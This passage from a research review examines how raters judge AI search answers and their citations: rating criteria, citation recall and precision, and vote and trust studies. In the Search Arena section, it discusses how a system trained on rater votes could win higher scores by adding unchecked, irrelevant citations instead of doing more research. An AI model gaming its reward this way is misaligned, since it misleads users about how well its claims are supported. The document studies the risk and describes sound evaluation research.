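The cautious answer is right. Ines finds it convincing, because she now believes that nobody knows and she has a reason to drop the oxygen theory. Paul looks for an explanation of yawning that he believes, and only the confident answer gives him one, so he prefers it. They split the same way over "helpful", since the person did ask for a cause. This time they disagree about what the criteria mean, so they could vote differently even if they weighted the criteria identically. If raters also tend to reward confidence in general, wording like this makes that easier to justify.

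Menick and colleagues handled doubt better in a separate task, in which raters judged single answers to trick questions while looking at a list of trusted correct answers. "Truthful" meant that the answer avoided false statements, so "I don't know" counted as truthful. "Informative" meant that it offered something potentially relevant, even if false. For example, "7 years of bad luck" is an informative but untruthful answer to what happens when you smash a mirror. The cautious answer about yawning would meet both criteria, while the confident one would only be informative. This method requires trusted answers written beforehand, which is rarely possible for open questions.

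### Other lists of criteria

Stelmakh and colleagues divided quality differently. For each pair of ASQA answers, they asked evaluators which was more comprehensive, which was more fluent, and which made the better overall impression. An answer was comprehensive if it had enough detail to explain why the question was ambiguous and how the possible answers were related. In each comparison, an answer got one point for a win and half a point for a tie, and the table gives the points as a percentage of the maximum. The researchers also checked how many specific versions of each question a reader could answer correctly from the text.

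| Source of the answer | Average words | Specific questions answered | Comprehensiveness | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage copied from Wikipedia | 197 | 36.1% | 44.4 | 42.2 | 37.8 |
| Model writing from one such passage | 63 | 25.7% | 36.7 | 38.9 | 41.1 |
| Model writing from memory | 63 | 8.4% | 35.6 | 32.2 | 21.1 |
| Trained people with background material | 65 | 94.3% | 86.7 | 82.2 | 88.9 |

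The copied passages did better than the model's answers on both criteria but slightly worse overall. Stelmakh and colleagues attribute this to length, since the passages were about three times as long and neither criterion rewarded brevity. With only 45 questions, the overall gap is one and a half votes, so it could easily be due to chance.

The model writing from memory scored almost the same on comprehensiveness as the model with a passage to read, but only about half as much overall, a gap of nine votes. The most likely reason is that the overall vote also reflected accuracy, which neither of the two criteria covered. The evidence is weak, because the researchers did the voting themselves and the two models may have faced different opponents.

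Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tried to work out what weights people use without asking them. They gathered 1.3 million preferences between long answers and used software to score a sample of about 5,000 pairs on nine qualities ("rubrics"), in some cases by prompting a language model. They then used logistic regression to find the weights that best predicted which answer people had preferred. The method is the same as for the Bradley–Terry model, except that the prediction depends on the differences between the two answers' rubric scores.

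| Rubric | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Logical organisation | 0.59 |
| Completeness | Whether every part of the question gets an answer | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | Enough information without redundancy | 0.17 |
| Use of examples | Whether there is a concrete example | 0.12 |
| Fluency | How clearly the answer communicates | 0.09 |
| Factuality | Whether the claims are accurate | 0.05 |
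| Specificity | Precision and depth instead of general statements | 0.04 |
| Grammar | Grammatical correctness | −0.04 |
| Relevance | Whether the answer addresses the question directly | −0.31 |

The researchers converted most of the scores to a scale of 1 to 5. If the weights apply to those scores, a one-point lead in coherence raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 64%, and a one-point lead in completeness raises it to 60%. Even a four-point lead in factuality, the largest possible, would raise it to only 55%.

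The low weight on factuality is weak evidence that people care very little about facts. About 70% of the sample came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where nobody had to compare two answers. The dataset counts a post as preferred if it was written later than another post but still got a higher score. Many people who upvoted it may not have been able to tell whether it was accurate. The software's factuality scores are also imperfect, and errors in a measure usually make its weight look smaller than it should be.

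The negative weight for relevance is even harder to take literally. Jahan and colleagues suggest that wordy answers may score highly on relevance without being popular. Overlap between the rubrics could also explain it. A language model scored relevance, coherence, fluency and completeness, and such scores tend to rise and fall together. The regression can then give one of them a large positive weight and another a negative one, even if people like both qualities.

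The weights predicted the preferred answer in 68.3% of test pairs, almost as often as GPT-4o (69.4%), the best of three language models that judged the same pairs directly. Giving GPT-4o the definitions of all nine rubrics raised its score only to 69.8%. People don't always agree on which answer is better either. WebGPT's contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time on their own comparisons.

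Nine rough scores combined with fixed weights can predict a crowd's average preference about as well as a language model can. Because the same weights apply to everyone, this method can't predict disagreements between individuals, such as Ines and Paul's over the kettle.

None of the nine rubrics corresponds to GopherCite's "convincing". Factuality is the closest, but it describes the answer rather than the reader's reaction to it. Plausibility is split between relevance and coherence, and "detailed, up to a point" is split among specificity, conciseness and perhaps examples. Splitting the criteria makes the rubrics easier to define but leaves nine qualities to weigh instead of five.

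### One overall vote or several?

Xu and colleagues make the strongest case against a single overall vote, concluding that an overall score "is not meaningful". Agreement among their experts ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some qualities that the experts weighed differently, such as completeness and conciseness, also conflict with each other.

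The experts agreed much more often than chance, so their overall votes must contain some information about quality. But an overall vote hides why an answer won. One expert compared two explanations of why men go bald on top but not at the sides. A person's answer began by saying that the matter seemed unsettled and then offered one theory. A model's answer gave two causes, hormones and exposure to the sun, with no such warning. The expert's vote recorded only a preference for the model's answer. The expert's written explanation gave the reasons, which were that the model's answer covered more causes and that the person's theory might not be entirely accurate. It also complained that both answers had left out genetics.

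Separate votes can show where a system is weak. Xu and colleagues collected earlier comparisons of human and model answers, including some from WebGPT and the study by Krishna, Roy and Iyyer. The table shows how often the human answer won.

| | Overall | Coherence | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against WebGPT models | 61% | 70% | 52% |
| Against Krishna, Roy and Iyyer's models | 81% | 87% | 95% |

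The WebGPT models nearly matched people on accuracy and lost mostly on coherence, while the other models were weakest on accuracy. These WebGPT pairs are different from the ones behind its 56% win rate over people. A team working on the WebGPT models could not have learned from the overall figure alone that it should focus on the writing.

Separate questions also make raters consider qualities they might otherwise skip, although a forced opinion may be little better than a guess. Factual accuracy, for example, came up only 20 times in the contractors' 50 explanations but 36 times in the experts' 50. The comparison is rough because the two groups judged different questions and the experts wrote about three times as much.

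An overall vote is quicker than separate ratings, and a reward model needs a single score to choose between answers anyway. Nakano and colleagues collected extra ratings, but these were little help in training, perhaps partly because they overlap. Xu and colleagues trained a small model only on WebGPT's overall votes, and it predicted the separate votes on accuracy about as well as the overall ones (63% and 62%, in pairs with one answer from a person and one from a model). This may be because answers that are good in one way tend to be good in others, or because raters decide which answer they like and then rate it higher on everything.

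Designers who drop the overall vote still need to decide how much weight each criterion gets. Suppose raters mark fluency from 0 to 3 and truthfulness as 0 or 1. Adding up the marks makes fluency three times as important as truthfulness, even if the designer never intended that. A false answer in perfect English gets 3 points, while a true answer in very poor English gets 1.

When the budget allows, it makes sense to have raters vote on each of a few qualities and then vote overall. The designer can then estimate how much weight raters gave each quality, much as Jahan and colleagues did, but from people's own judgements of each quality. If the weights look wrong, for example because fluency counts for more than accuracy, the designer can choose different ones and recalculate the results without collecting new votes. If the separate votes predict the overall vote badly, either raters weigh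 the qualities very differently from one another, or they care about something that isn't on the list.

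## What can a rater learn about a citation without opening it?

Raters for WebGPT and GopherCite mostly did not open the cited pages, so what they could learn about a citation depended on what the designer showed them, which ranged from several quoted passages to nothing.

### Why forbid opening links?

Opening links takes time. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, paid crowd workers to open the pages that four search systems had cited. The workers needed about four minutes for each answer with citations, so a rater would spend about eight minutes on a pair before comparing them. Answers can now be much longer. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, tested public search systems, including "deep research" modes that search many times and then write a report. Reports from GPT-5's deep research mode averaged about 200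 citations (about 142 statements with 1.4 citations each). At 30 seconds per citation, a rater would need more than three hours to check two such reports.

Forbidding raters to open links also gives them all the same evidence. If one rater opens three pages and another opens none, they vote based on different information. Pages can also change between visits or be behind a paywall. The software that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used could not retrieve about 15% of the cited pages.

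GopherCite's reward model received the question, the answer and the quotation, but not the rest of the page, because Menick and colleagues wanted it to have the same information as the raters. If a rater had opened the page and rejected an answer because of the paragraph after the quotation, the model would have been trained on that vote without seeing the text that explained it.

More fundamentally, Nakano and colleagues argued that support is easier to judge than truth. A rater needs some chemistry to decide whether bread goes stale because its starch hardens, but only needs to read a passage to decide whether it backs up that claim. Claims can also be vague or subjective, which makes it hard to write a procedure for judging their truth. A procedure for judging support can be much more exact, so raters should agree more often, and a team should need fewer votes to train a reward model.

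This is a good argument for showing raters the passages, as WebGPT did. It does not justify showing a bare link and forbidding raters to open it, because they can't judge support that way either. GopherCite's comparison with Reddit was uneven because its merged text included a quotation that raters could check the claim against, while the Reddit answers had to contain a link but not a quotation.

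### The case for letting raters click

Opening the cited pages may reduce consistency between raters less than one might expect. Liu and colleagues had three people judge each of 250 answers with the cited pages open, and any two of them agreed more than 82% of the time on every type of judgement. WebGPT's contractors, who worked from passages on the screen, agreed on 73% of their choices between answers. These figures show that trained raters can open pages and still usually agree, but not that opening pages improves agreement, because choosing between answers is a different task from checking a citation.

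Forbidding raters from following links doesn't guarantee speed either, since a WebGPT comparison took about ten minutes. Nakano and colleagues also suspected that this rule may have biased their raters against Reddit answers that contained links.

The main objection to showing raters only titles and addresses is that training on their votes does not reward correct citations. To these raters, the citations of a careful system look much the same as those of a system that attaches a relevant-looking page to every sentence. Readers of the finished product can open the pages, so they may find errors that raters had no chance to penalize.

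### What each display can reveal

A title and an address show what a page is about and who publishes it, but they can mislead a rater even when the page is real and relevant. Asked for the most famous building in Rennes, GopherCite named the cathedral and cited a page called "Rennes Cathedral". The title makes the citation look sound, but the quotation stated only that the cathedral was a Roman Catholic church and had been a listed monument since 1906. It didn't mention fame, and the answer was not marked "supported".

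A rater who sees only a quotation can also reject a sound citation. Another question was which town in West Yorkshire on the River Aire has a rugby league team. GopherCite answered "Castleford" and quoted a sentence about the team. This answer wasn't marked as supported either, because the sentence didn't mention the river or the county, although the page presumably did.

GopherCite's main task hid the page's address, which made it harder to judge the publisher. When someone asked where wild sockeye salmon come from, GopherCite named the Pacific near Alaska and praised how clean and cold the water was. The answer was marked both plausible and supported, even though sockeye also come from Canada and Russia. The quotation began "Our sockeye salmon are 100% wild", so it evidently came from a seller describing its own fish. A shop's address would have made this more obvious, although "our" was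 already a strong hint. Raters were told to treat every quotation as if it came from Wikipedia, which discouraged them from acting on such hints.

WebGPT's raters also saw the name of the site, so they could judge the publisher and the evidence together.

Short passages are also quicker to check than whole pages. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen et al., 2023) had systems cite 100-word passages partly for this reason. *SEMQA* (Schuster, Lelkes et al., 2023) tested answers made largely of word-for-word extracts, each marked with its source. Raters took less than half as long per word to assess these answers as paraphrased ones with ordinary citations. The time saved per answer was smaller, because the answers with extracts were generally longer.

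Once a claim is a word-for-word extract, the main thing left to check is whether it has been taken out of context. That is hard to do without the page. Here is an invented answer to the question of whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis:

> Yes, it does. Source: "Looking after your hands", a hospital's website. Quotation: "Cracking your knuckles wears down the joint and eventually leads to arthritis."

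The hospital's page lists this sentence under the heading "Common myths", so the quotation is misleading even though it is exact and the source is reliable. Without the heading, it appears to support the whole answer. A rater might have doubted a bare link, but the quotation removes that doubt. If the page had been called "Five myths about your hands", the rater could have spotted the problem from the title.

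The table compares what raters can notice under each design if they can't open any pages.

| Fault | Title and address | Title and quotation | Quotation, title and site name | Everything removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable site | Often | Sometimes, from the title or tone | Often | No |
| Invented page | Only if the address looks odd | Rarely | Rarely | No |
| Real page without the claimed information | Only if the title is off topic | Often, if the quotation is genuine | Often, if the quotation is genuine | No |
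| Quotation out of context | No quotation to judge | Only if the title gives a clue | Only if the title or site gives a clue | No |
| One-sided selection of sources | Only if the rater knows the subject | Only if the rater knows the subject | Only if the rater knows the subject | No |

GopherCite and WebGPT didn't need raters to catch invented pages or quotations, because their software copied the text from pages it had retrieved. A designer comparing other systems can't assume that they do the same. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) lists quotations that don't appear on the cited page among the known faults of language models. A quotation from one of these other systems is useful only if software first checks that it is on the page.

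Removing all citation information lets a designer compare the text of two answers when only one of them has citations, as in WebGPT's comparison with Reddit. But the result doesn't measure the quality of the citations.

### Supported answers can be false

In 2022, Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on trick questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people may answer by repeating common misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of the answers both plausible and supported when they saw each answer with its quotation, but only 22.2% both truthful and informative when they compared the same answers, without the quotations, to trusted answers.

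Two examples show how a false answer can pass:

- Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings". It quoted a passage containing the drink's slogan, "it gives you wings".
- Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them". It quoted a description of the main character of *Fahrenheit 451*, a novel in which firemen burn outlawed books along with the houses they are hidden in.

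Each answer replies directly to the question, so it is plausible. Each quotation contains the claim, so raters can tick "supported" without considering whether the passage is an advertisement or a summary of a novel. Strictly, they should have ticked that box only if the evidence convinced them that the answer was true. Their comments suggest that they knew the claims weren't literally true. Menick and colleagues had not covered such cases in their rater training, and clearer instructions would probably have prevented some of these ticks.

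The other problem is that some true answers have nothing to quote, and clearer instructions would not solve it. Hardly any web pages explain that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, but many discuss the myth that we use only 10% of our brains. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, GopherCite answered "all of it", quoted one of these pages, and passed every test. Requiring a quotation for every answer favors false answers that appear on a web page over true ones that don't.

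Quotations made almost no difference to GopherCite's combined score for truth and informativeness on TruthfulQA. Gopher, the language model it was built on, scored 21.2% without them. WebGPT did better, with 54% of its answers both true and informative. Nakano and colleagues attributed its gains over GPT-3 to more reliable sources, which came partly from the search engine's filtering and partly from their instructions to raters. WebGPT and GopherCite used different language models and searched in different ways, so comparing their scores does not establish that showing the site's name explains the gap.

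A true claim can also have a bad citation. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that some claims were supported only by pages the system had found but never cited. For ChatGPT, these claims had an average factuality score of 3.33, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by their own citations. The difference is small, so a missing or misplaced citation is only a weak sign that the claim is false.

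### Cherry-picked evidence

Both founding teams worried that their method would reward cherry-picking. The rater sees only the sources the system selected. A passage that flatly confirms the answer is usually more convincing than one that reports mixed evidence, so the answer that cites it wins more votes. A reward model trained on those votes then favours such passages, whether or not they reflect the evidence as a whole.

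Menick and colleagues gave the example of an answer that cites a single study. It may convince a rater who doesn't know that several later studies failed to reproduce the result. Nakano and colleagues thought they saw early signs of this problem in WebGPT, which usually accepted whatever a question assumed.

Opening the link doesn't help much here, because the study exists, the quotation is accurate, and the page may not mention the failed attempts. The rater would have to search for evidence that neither answer cites, which is the independent research these designs were meant to avoid.

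Both teams suggested giving this work to an opponent, a method called debate. One system answers and cites its evidence, another looks for evidence against the answer, and the rater sees both. Suppose the first system answers that people yawn to take in more oxygen, and quotes a health website. The opponent could quote the pure-oxygen experiment that contradicts this, so the rater wouldn't need to find the experiment or already know about it.

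Debate might also help with claims that are hard to support with a quotation, such as Menick and colleagues' example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. To support this claim directly, a system would have to list every president's occupations, but an opponent could refute it with one counterexample. If the opponent finds none, the rater has some reason to believe the claim, although how much depends on how well the opponent searched.

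The weakness of this proposal is that an opponent can cherry-pick sources too. There is a web page against almost any true claim, and an opponent that gains from convincing raters will learn which of these pages persuade them. The rater then has to decide which of two conflicting sources to believe. That is close to judging the truth directly, so judging support loses some of its advantage.

One-sided answers are still common. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked 168 questions on contested subjects and called an answer one-sided if it didn't contain points both for and against. Across five deep research modes, between 55% and 95% of the answers were one-sided, partly because the questions were often leading. One asked why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, and a system that simply answers it will give points on one side. But Nakano and colleagues noticed that WebGPT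 had the same habit of accepting a question's framing.

### Recall and precision

When people do open the sources, they usually calculate two figures. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their cited pages fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Liu and colleagues treated each sentence as one statement. The invented answer below explains why honey keeps so well and cites five pages, A to E.

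| Sentence | Cited pages | Relevant content of the pages |
|---|---|---|
| Honey keeps for years because it contains very little water. | A and B | A covers the whole sentence; B is about beehives and covers none of it |
| It is also acidic and contains a little hydrogen peroxide. | C and D | C covers only the acidity; D covers only the hydrogen peroxide |
| People have eaten honey from ancient Egyptian tombs. | E | E mentions honey in the tombs, but not anyone eating it |
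| Honey can still ferment if it absorbs water. | None | None |

The cited pages fully support the first two sentences out of four, so citation recall is 2/4, or 50%.

Citation A counts toward precision because it supports its sentence on its own. C and D count because they support their sentence only together. B doesn't count because it is irrelevant, and E doesn't count because part of its sentence has no support. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%.

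A designer needs to know both recall and precision. If a system cited a hundred pages for every sentence, recall could be high while precision was very low. If it cited a correct source for one sentence and none for the other nine, precision would be 100% and recall 10%.

Liu and colleagues required a citation for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. WebGPT's raters could accept common knowledge without a source, so an answer they considered fully supported could have low citation recall under Liu and colleagues' rule.

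Gao and colleagues automated both measures in a benchmark called ALCE, using a language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. For recall, the model judges whether a sentence follows from all its cited passages joined together. For precision, the sentence must first pass that test. A citation then fails if its passage can't support the sentence alone and the remaining passages can. In the honey example, B fails because A is enough without it. C passes because D alone doesn't support the claim about acidity. The results are again 50% and 60%.

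An answer can score well on its citations without being good. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it, so they also measured fluency and correctness.

### When useful answers had worse citations

Liu and colleagues used these measures on four commercial systems in early 2023, with 1,450 questions for each. On average, recall was 51.5% and precision was 74.5%. YouChat rarely cited anything, which lowered the average recall a lot. The other three systems averaged 65% recall.

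| System | Perceived usefulness (1 to 5) | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |

The system with the most accurate citations seemed the least useful, and the one with the least accurate citations seemed the most useful. The correlation between citation accuracy and perceived usefulness was −0.96, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

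The raters scored usefulness before they assessed the citations, so they were in much the same position as a rater who can't open links. On average, they gave the lowest usefulness scores to the system whose citations were most often right.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to Bing Chat copying more from its sources. Copied text nearly always matches the page it came from, but it may not answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution, which were accurately cited but irrelevant. A system that copies less can write something more relevant, but it is also more likely to add claims that its sources don't contain.

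The correlation is limited evidence because it comes from only four systems, whose usefulness scores all lie within 0.28 points of one another. It also compares averages for whole systems, so it doesn't show that a wrong citation makes a particular answer seem more useful. But it does show that a designer can't use perceived usefulness in place of checking citations.

### How often do current systems cite wrongly?

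Recent studies still find many wrong citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, 11 of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on research questions. The table gives the range across those 11 models and across the systems in two other studies.

| Study | Systems | Who judged | Citations that supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Four search systems, early 2023 | People | 64–90% |
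| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Web search and deep research systems, August 2025 | A language model | 31–79% |
| Onweller and colleagues | 11 models with web search, published May 2026 | A language model | 39–77% |

The questions and rules differed between studies, and the later answers often came from much longer searches, so these figures don't show that citations have become worse since 2023. Language models also make mistakes as judges. On 100 checks by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, the correlation between the model's judgements and people's was only 0.62. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so they may have counted some errors that a human reader would not. Still, almost a quarter of the citations failed for even the best model in their study.

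Their results also show how little a title and an address can reveal. For all 11 models, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic. The failures were mostly in the details, such as a number or a date that the page didn't support. A rater who saw only titles and addresses would probably find the citations from both the best and the worst model respectable, although about eight in ten would hold up for the best model and about four in ten for the worst.

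Onweller and colleagues found that citations became less accurate when two models were allowed more tool calls, such as searches. As the limit rose from 2 calls to 150, the share of citations that passed the fact check fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over the same range, at least 92% of the links worked and at least 92% of the pages were relevant. The answers based on the most research would therefore have looked as well sourced as the others.

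Invented pages are less common. Rao and colleagues tested links from ten models and systems, mostly from 2025, and found that between 5% and 18% didn't open. They looked up the dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Between 3% and 13% of all links were dead and had no archived copy. These pages probably never existed, although the archive misses some real pages.

Dead links are also the easiest fault to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool for checking links, fewer than 1% of the links in the final answers were confirmed dead. Software can run the same check before raters see the answers, so raters have little reason to do it themselves. To judge whether a working page supports the claim, a rater needs a passage from it, and sometimes the whole page.

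## Do citations win votes even when they do not support the answer?

A rater who sees only titles and links can't tell accurate citations from careless ones, but careless citations might still not win votes, because the rater might ignore citations altogether. The concern that they do win votes rests on three claims: citations make readers trust an answer more, they win it more votes, and inaccurate citations do both as well as accurate ones. Researchers have tested some of these claims much better than others.

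### Votes from the public

Search Arena is the largest source of votes on answers with citations. Miroyan and colleagues collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models from 18 March to 8 May 2025. The 11,650 users came from 136 countries and could ask anything. Only about a fifth of their requests were for a specific fact, and the rest were for things such as analysis, recommendations or instructions.

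Each company formats citations in its own way, which could reveal who made a model. The site therefore switched at random between the company's format and a standard one, and the format made no significant difference to the votes.

Answers with more citations were more likely to win. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so in an otherwise even match, a one-unit lead on the study's normalised scale goes with a 55% chance of winning. The link was strongest for requests for analysis. It was not significant for requests for guidance, such as help with debugging, perhaps because users can try the instructions and see whether they work.

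Miroyan and colleagues also sorted the cited pages by type of site and estimated a coefficient for each type, controlling for the number of citations.

| Type of site cited | Coefficient | Chance of winning an even match with a one-unit lead |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and coding sites | 0.073 | 51.8% |
| Community sites and blogs | 0.061 | 51.5% |
| Social media | 0.057 | 51.4% |
| Wikipedia and similar sites | −0.071 | 48.2% |

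Answers citing Wikipedia tended to lose here, whereas GopherCite's raters had to assume that Wikipedia was always correct. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers and suggest that they lost because Wikipedia articles are often long and only loosely related to the question, and because they are a poor source for recent events. In one example, a user who asked about sports news preferred an answer based on a news outlet's sports pages, which had more recent information, to one based on Wikipedia. That user may have wanted newer facts, whatever their source.

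The categories are also rough. The Wikipedia group includes wikiHow, a site of how-to guides, and the community group includes sites with "blog" in their address, so it could contain a company's official blog.

The same doubt applies to the number of citations, since voters may be rewarding better material rather than the links to it. A side experiment by Miroyan and colleagues shows that this is possible. They compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on Arena's ordinary chat page, and hid the citations. The two versions were about even overall, with 143 votes for the one with search, 156 for the one without and 245 ties. But the version with search did significantly better on requests for facts.

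Citing more pages is also far from decisive. Reasoning models, which reason at length before answering, tended to cite fewer pages than similar models that don't, but the top two models in the ranking were both reasoning models.

### How a language model sorted the citations

To find out whether voters cared if citations were accurate, Miroyan and colleagues took about 100 conversations from each of eight types of request. They downloaded the cited pages and dropped conversations where this failed, which left 780 conversations and more than 20,000 pages. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then split each answer into claims, matched each claim with its citation, and compared the claim with the text of the cited page.

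The model labelled each citation as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Suppose an answer claims that the Eiffel Tower is repainted about every seven years. A page that gives the same interval supports the claim, a page about the tower's lifts is irrelevant, and a page that gives an interval of twenty years contradicts the claim. The researchers counted the citations of each kind in each answer and added the counts to the Bradley–Terry model.

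| Citations that | Coefficient | Chance of winning an even match with a one-unit lead |
|---|---|---|
| support the claim | 0.285 | 57.1% |
| are irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 | 56.8% |
| contradict the claim | Not significant | |

Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. This is the main evidence that voters reward citations without checking them, but it has several weaknesses.

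The labels don't cover every case. A page that says only that workers repaint the tower "regularly" neither fully supports the claim nor contradicts it, and the instructions reserved "irrelevant" for pages that had nothing to do with the claim. Among the citations labelled irrelevant, the researchers found some sources that were loosely related to the claim and some claims that went slightly beyond what the page said. A voter who accepts one of these citations makes a smaller mistake than one who accepts a page about lifts. Human experts checked some of the labels, but Miroyan and colleagues don't report how often the experts agreed with the model.

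Answer length may also explain some of the apparent preference for irrelevant citations. Search Arena's voters tended to prefer longer answers, which usually make more claims and so have room for more citations of every kind. The paper doesn't mention controlling for length in this part of the analysis.

The sample is also small, at 780 conversations, so the two coefficients could look almost equal even if voters moderately favoured supporting citations. Contradictions may have been too rare for a penalty to show up.

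Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis "purely correlational", so it can't show that adding an irrelevant citation would win votes. But the correlation may still cause problems in training because, as Hou and colleagues point out, a model can learn to rely on a feature that doesn't cause people's preferences. A system trained with a reward model could then earn higher scores by adding citations, which is much easier than doing more research.

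### Researchers preferred fewer citations

Hou and colleagues studied citations in two sets of votes by researchers. The larger set, from SciArena, had 12,249 votes on 23 models after they excluded ties, votes for "both bad" and pairs in which either answer had no citations. The smaller set came from ResearchQA, a collection of research questions drawn from survey articles. It had 169 usable votes comparing GPT-4.1 mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash, cast by annotators from a pool of 31 with PhD-level training. Voters in both sets could look at the cited sources.

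They measured the number of citations and their variety separately. The measure of variety is Shannon entropy:

variety = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of an answer's citations that go to a given source, and the sum runs over all the answer's sources. Three invented answers show how this differs from counting.

| Answer | What it cites | Number of citations | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | One paper, eight times | 8 | 0 |
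| Q | Four papers, twice each | 8 | 2 |
| R | Four papers, once each | 4 | 2 |

The statistical model predicted each vote from the differences between the two answers. It controlled for length and for how much each answer contained that the other did not. For SciArena, it also accounted for the strength of each system and for variation between subjects and types of question. The results below are the percentage-point changes in an answer's chance of winning when its lead on a measure grows by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation in that measure).

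| Measure | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Mismatches between the text and the reference list | Not measured | −10.1 |

Researchers tended to prefer answers with fewer but more varied citations. Because the model includes both measures, the negative figure for citation count mostly describes answers that cite more without drawing on a wider range of sources. Of the three invented answers, R would do best, followed by Q and then P.

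These effects are small in SciArena and uncertain in ResearchQA. The margin of error runs from 0.1 to 3.5 points for variety in SciArena, and from −12.9 to almost zero for the number of citations in ResearchQA.

A mismatch means that a citation number in the text has no entry in the reference list, or that an entry in the list has no number in the text. Researchers clearly penalised mismatches, but they could see them without opening any sources. The penalty shows that they looked at the citations, but it does not show whether they checked them against the claims.

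### Why the studies disagree

The two teams may disagree less than they seem to, because they may have counted different things. Miroyan and colleagues use "number of citations" and "number of cited sources" interchangeably. If they counted each source once, their result is closer to Hou and colleagues' finding on variety, which was also positive.

Search Arena and SciArena also generate answers differently. On Search Arena, each system did its own searching, so a long list of sources could be a sign of more research. SciArena gives both models the same papers, which removes most of that advantage. Once the researchers also control for length and content, extra citations indicate little besides repetition.

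Voters and questions differ too. Someone who asks which laptop to buy may see ten sources as ten opinions, while a researcher may recognise several of the cited papers and notice that one is barely relevant to the sentence. Format could also contribute, because SciArena's answers name authors and years in the text, and four citations in a row can take up most of a line. But ResearchQA mostly uses short numbers and its result is in the same direction, so clutter can't be the whole explanation.

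Search Arena's citations were clickable, so its voters could also open the sources. This weakens access to the sources as an explanation. Neither analysis includes data on whether voters opened them.

Hou and colleagues didn't measure whether the cited papers supported the claims, so their results don't contradict the finding on irrelevant citations. They do show that we can't assume people generally prefer more citations. A reward model trained on experts' votes may favour fewer citations, while one trained on the public's votes may favour more.

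### Citations raise trust a little

Experiments can show cause because researchers randomly assign which citations people see. In the largest, *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 people in the United States the answers that Google's AI search gave to nine questions, such as whether more gun control would lead to less crime. The text of each answer was the same for everyone. One group of 814 people saw the answers without references, and another of 785 saw them with clickable references. The remaining groups were for testing other features.

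Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 for whether it was accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy, and the trust score was the average of these ratings. References raised the trust score by 0.091 points and people's willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.121 points on the same scale. Both effects were statistically significant but small. References made a significant difference for only three of the nine questions when each was analyzed separately.

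In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask ten questions each. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers cut each one to three sentences. Each participant saw answers with zero, one or five citations and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

| Citations per answer | Average trust |
|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
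| Five | 8.17 |

Having a citation raised trust, but five citations did not raise it significantly more than one. These results are less certain than reported, because the analysis treats about 3,000 ratings as independent when each person gave about ten of them. If one group happened to contain more trusting people, this would affect all of their ratings. Still, the result agrees with the much larger experiment.

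It is therefore fairly well established that citations raise trust a little, at least among American readers who rate one answer at a time. Both experiments took place in March and April 2024, when about a third of Li and Aral's participants had never used an AI search engine. People may since have become more used to citations, or more suspicious of them. Li and Aral did not find that the effect of references depended significantly on how often people used such tools.

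### Trust is not the same as a vote

A reader can trust an answer more without voting for it. Nearly all answers on Search Arena have citations, so any benefit from having them may cancel out when two answers are compared. Citations would then win votes only if having more of them than the other answer helped, and Ding and colleagues found no clear gain in trust from having five citations instead of one. Their experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that answers win on Search Arena because they have more citations.

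Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, came closer to testing votes. They asked 21 crowd workers which of two answers they trusted more. One answer came from relevant web passages. The other was deliberately worse, because the model either wrote it from memory or covered only one side of the topic. Workers then saw the same two answers with extra information and chose again. In one version of the test, the better answer came with a list of sources, and in another, each of its statements linked to its source. In both, the worse answer carried a notice that it had no traceable origin. In the third version, workers saw a note on how much of the topic each answer covered.

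Workers picked the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without this information and in 165 with it. They switched from the worse answer to the better one in 69 comparisons, 50 of them in the two versions about sources.

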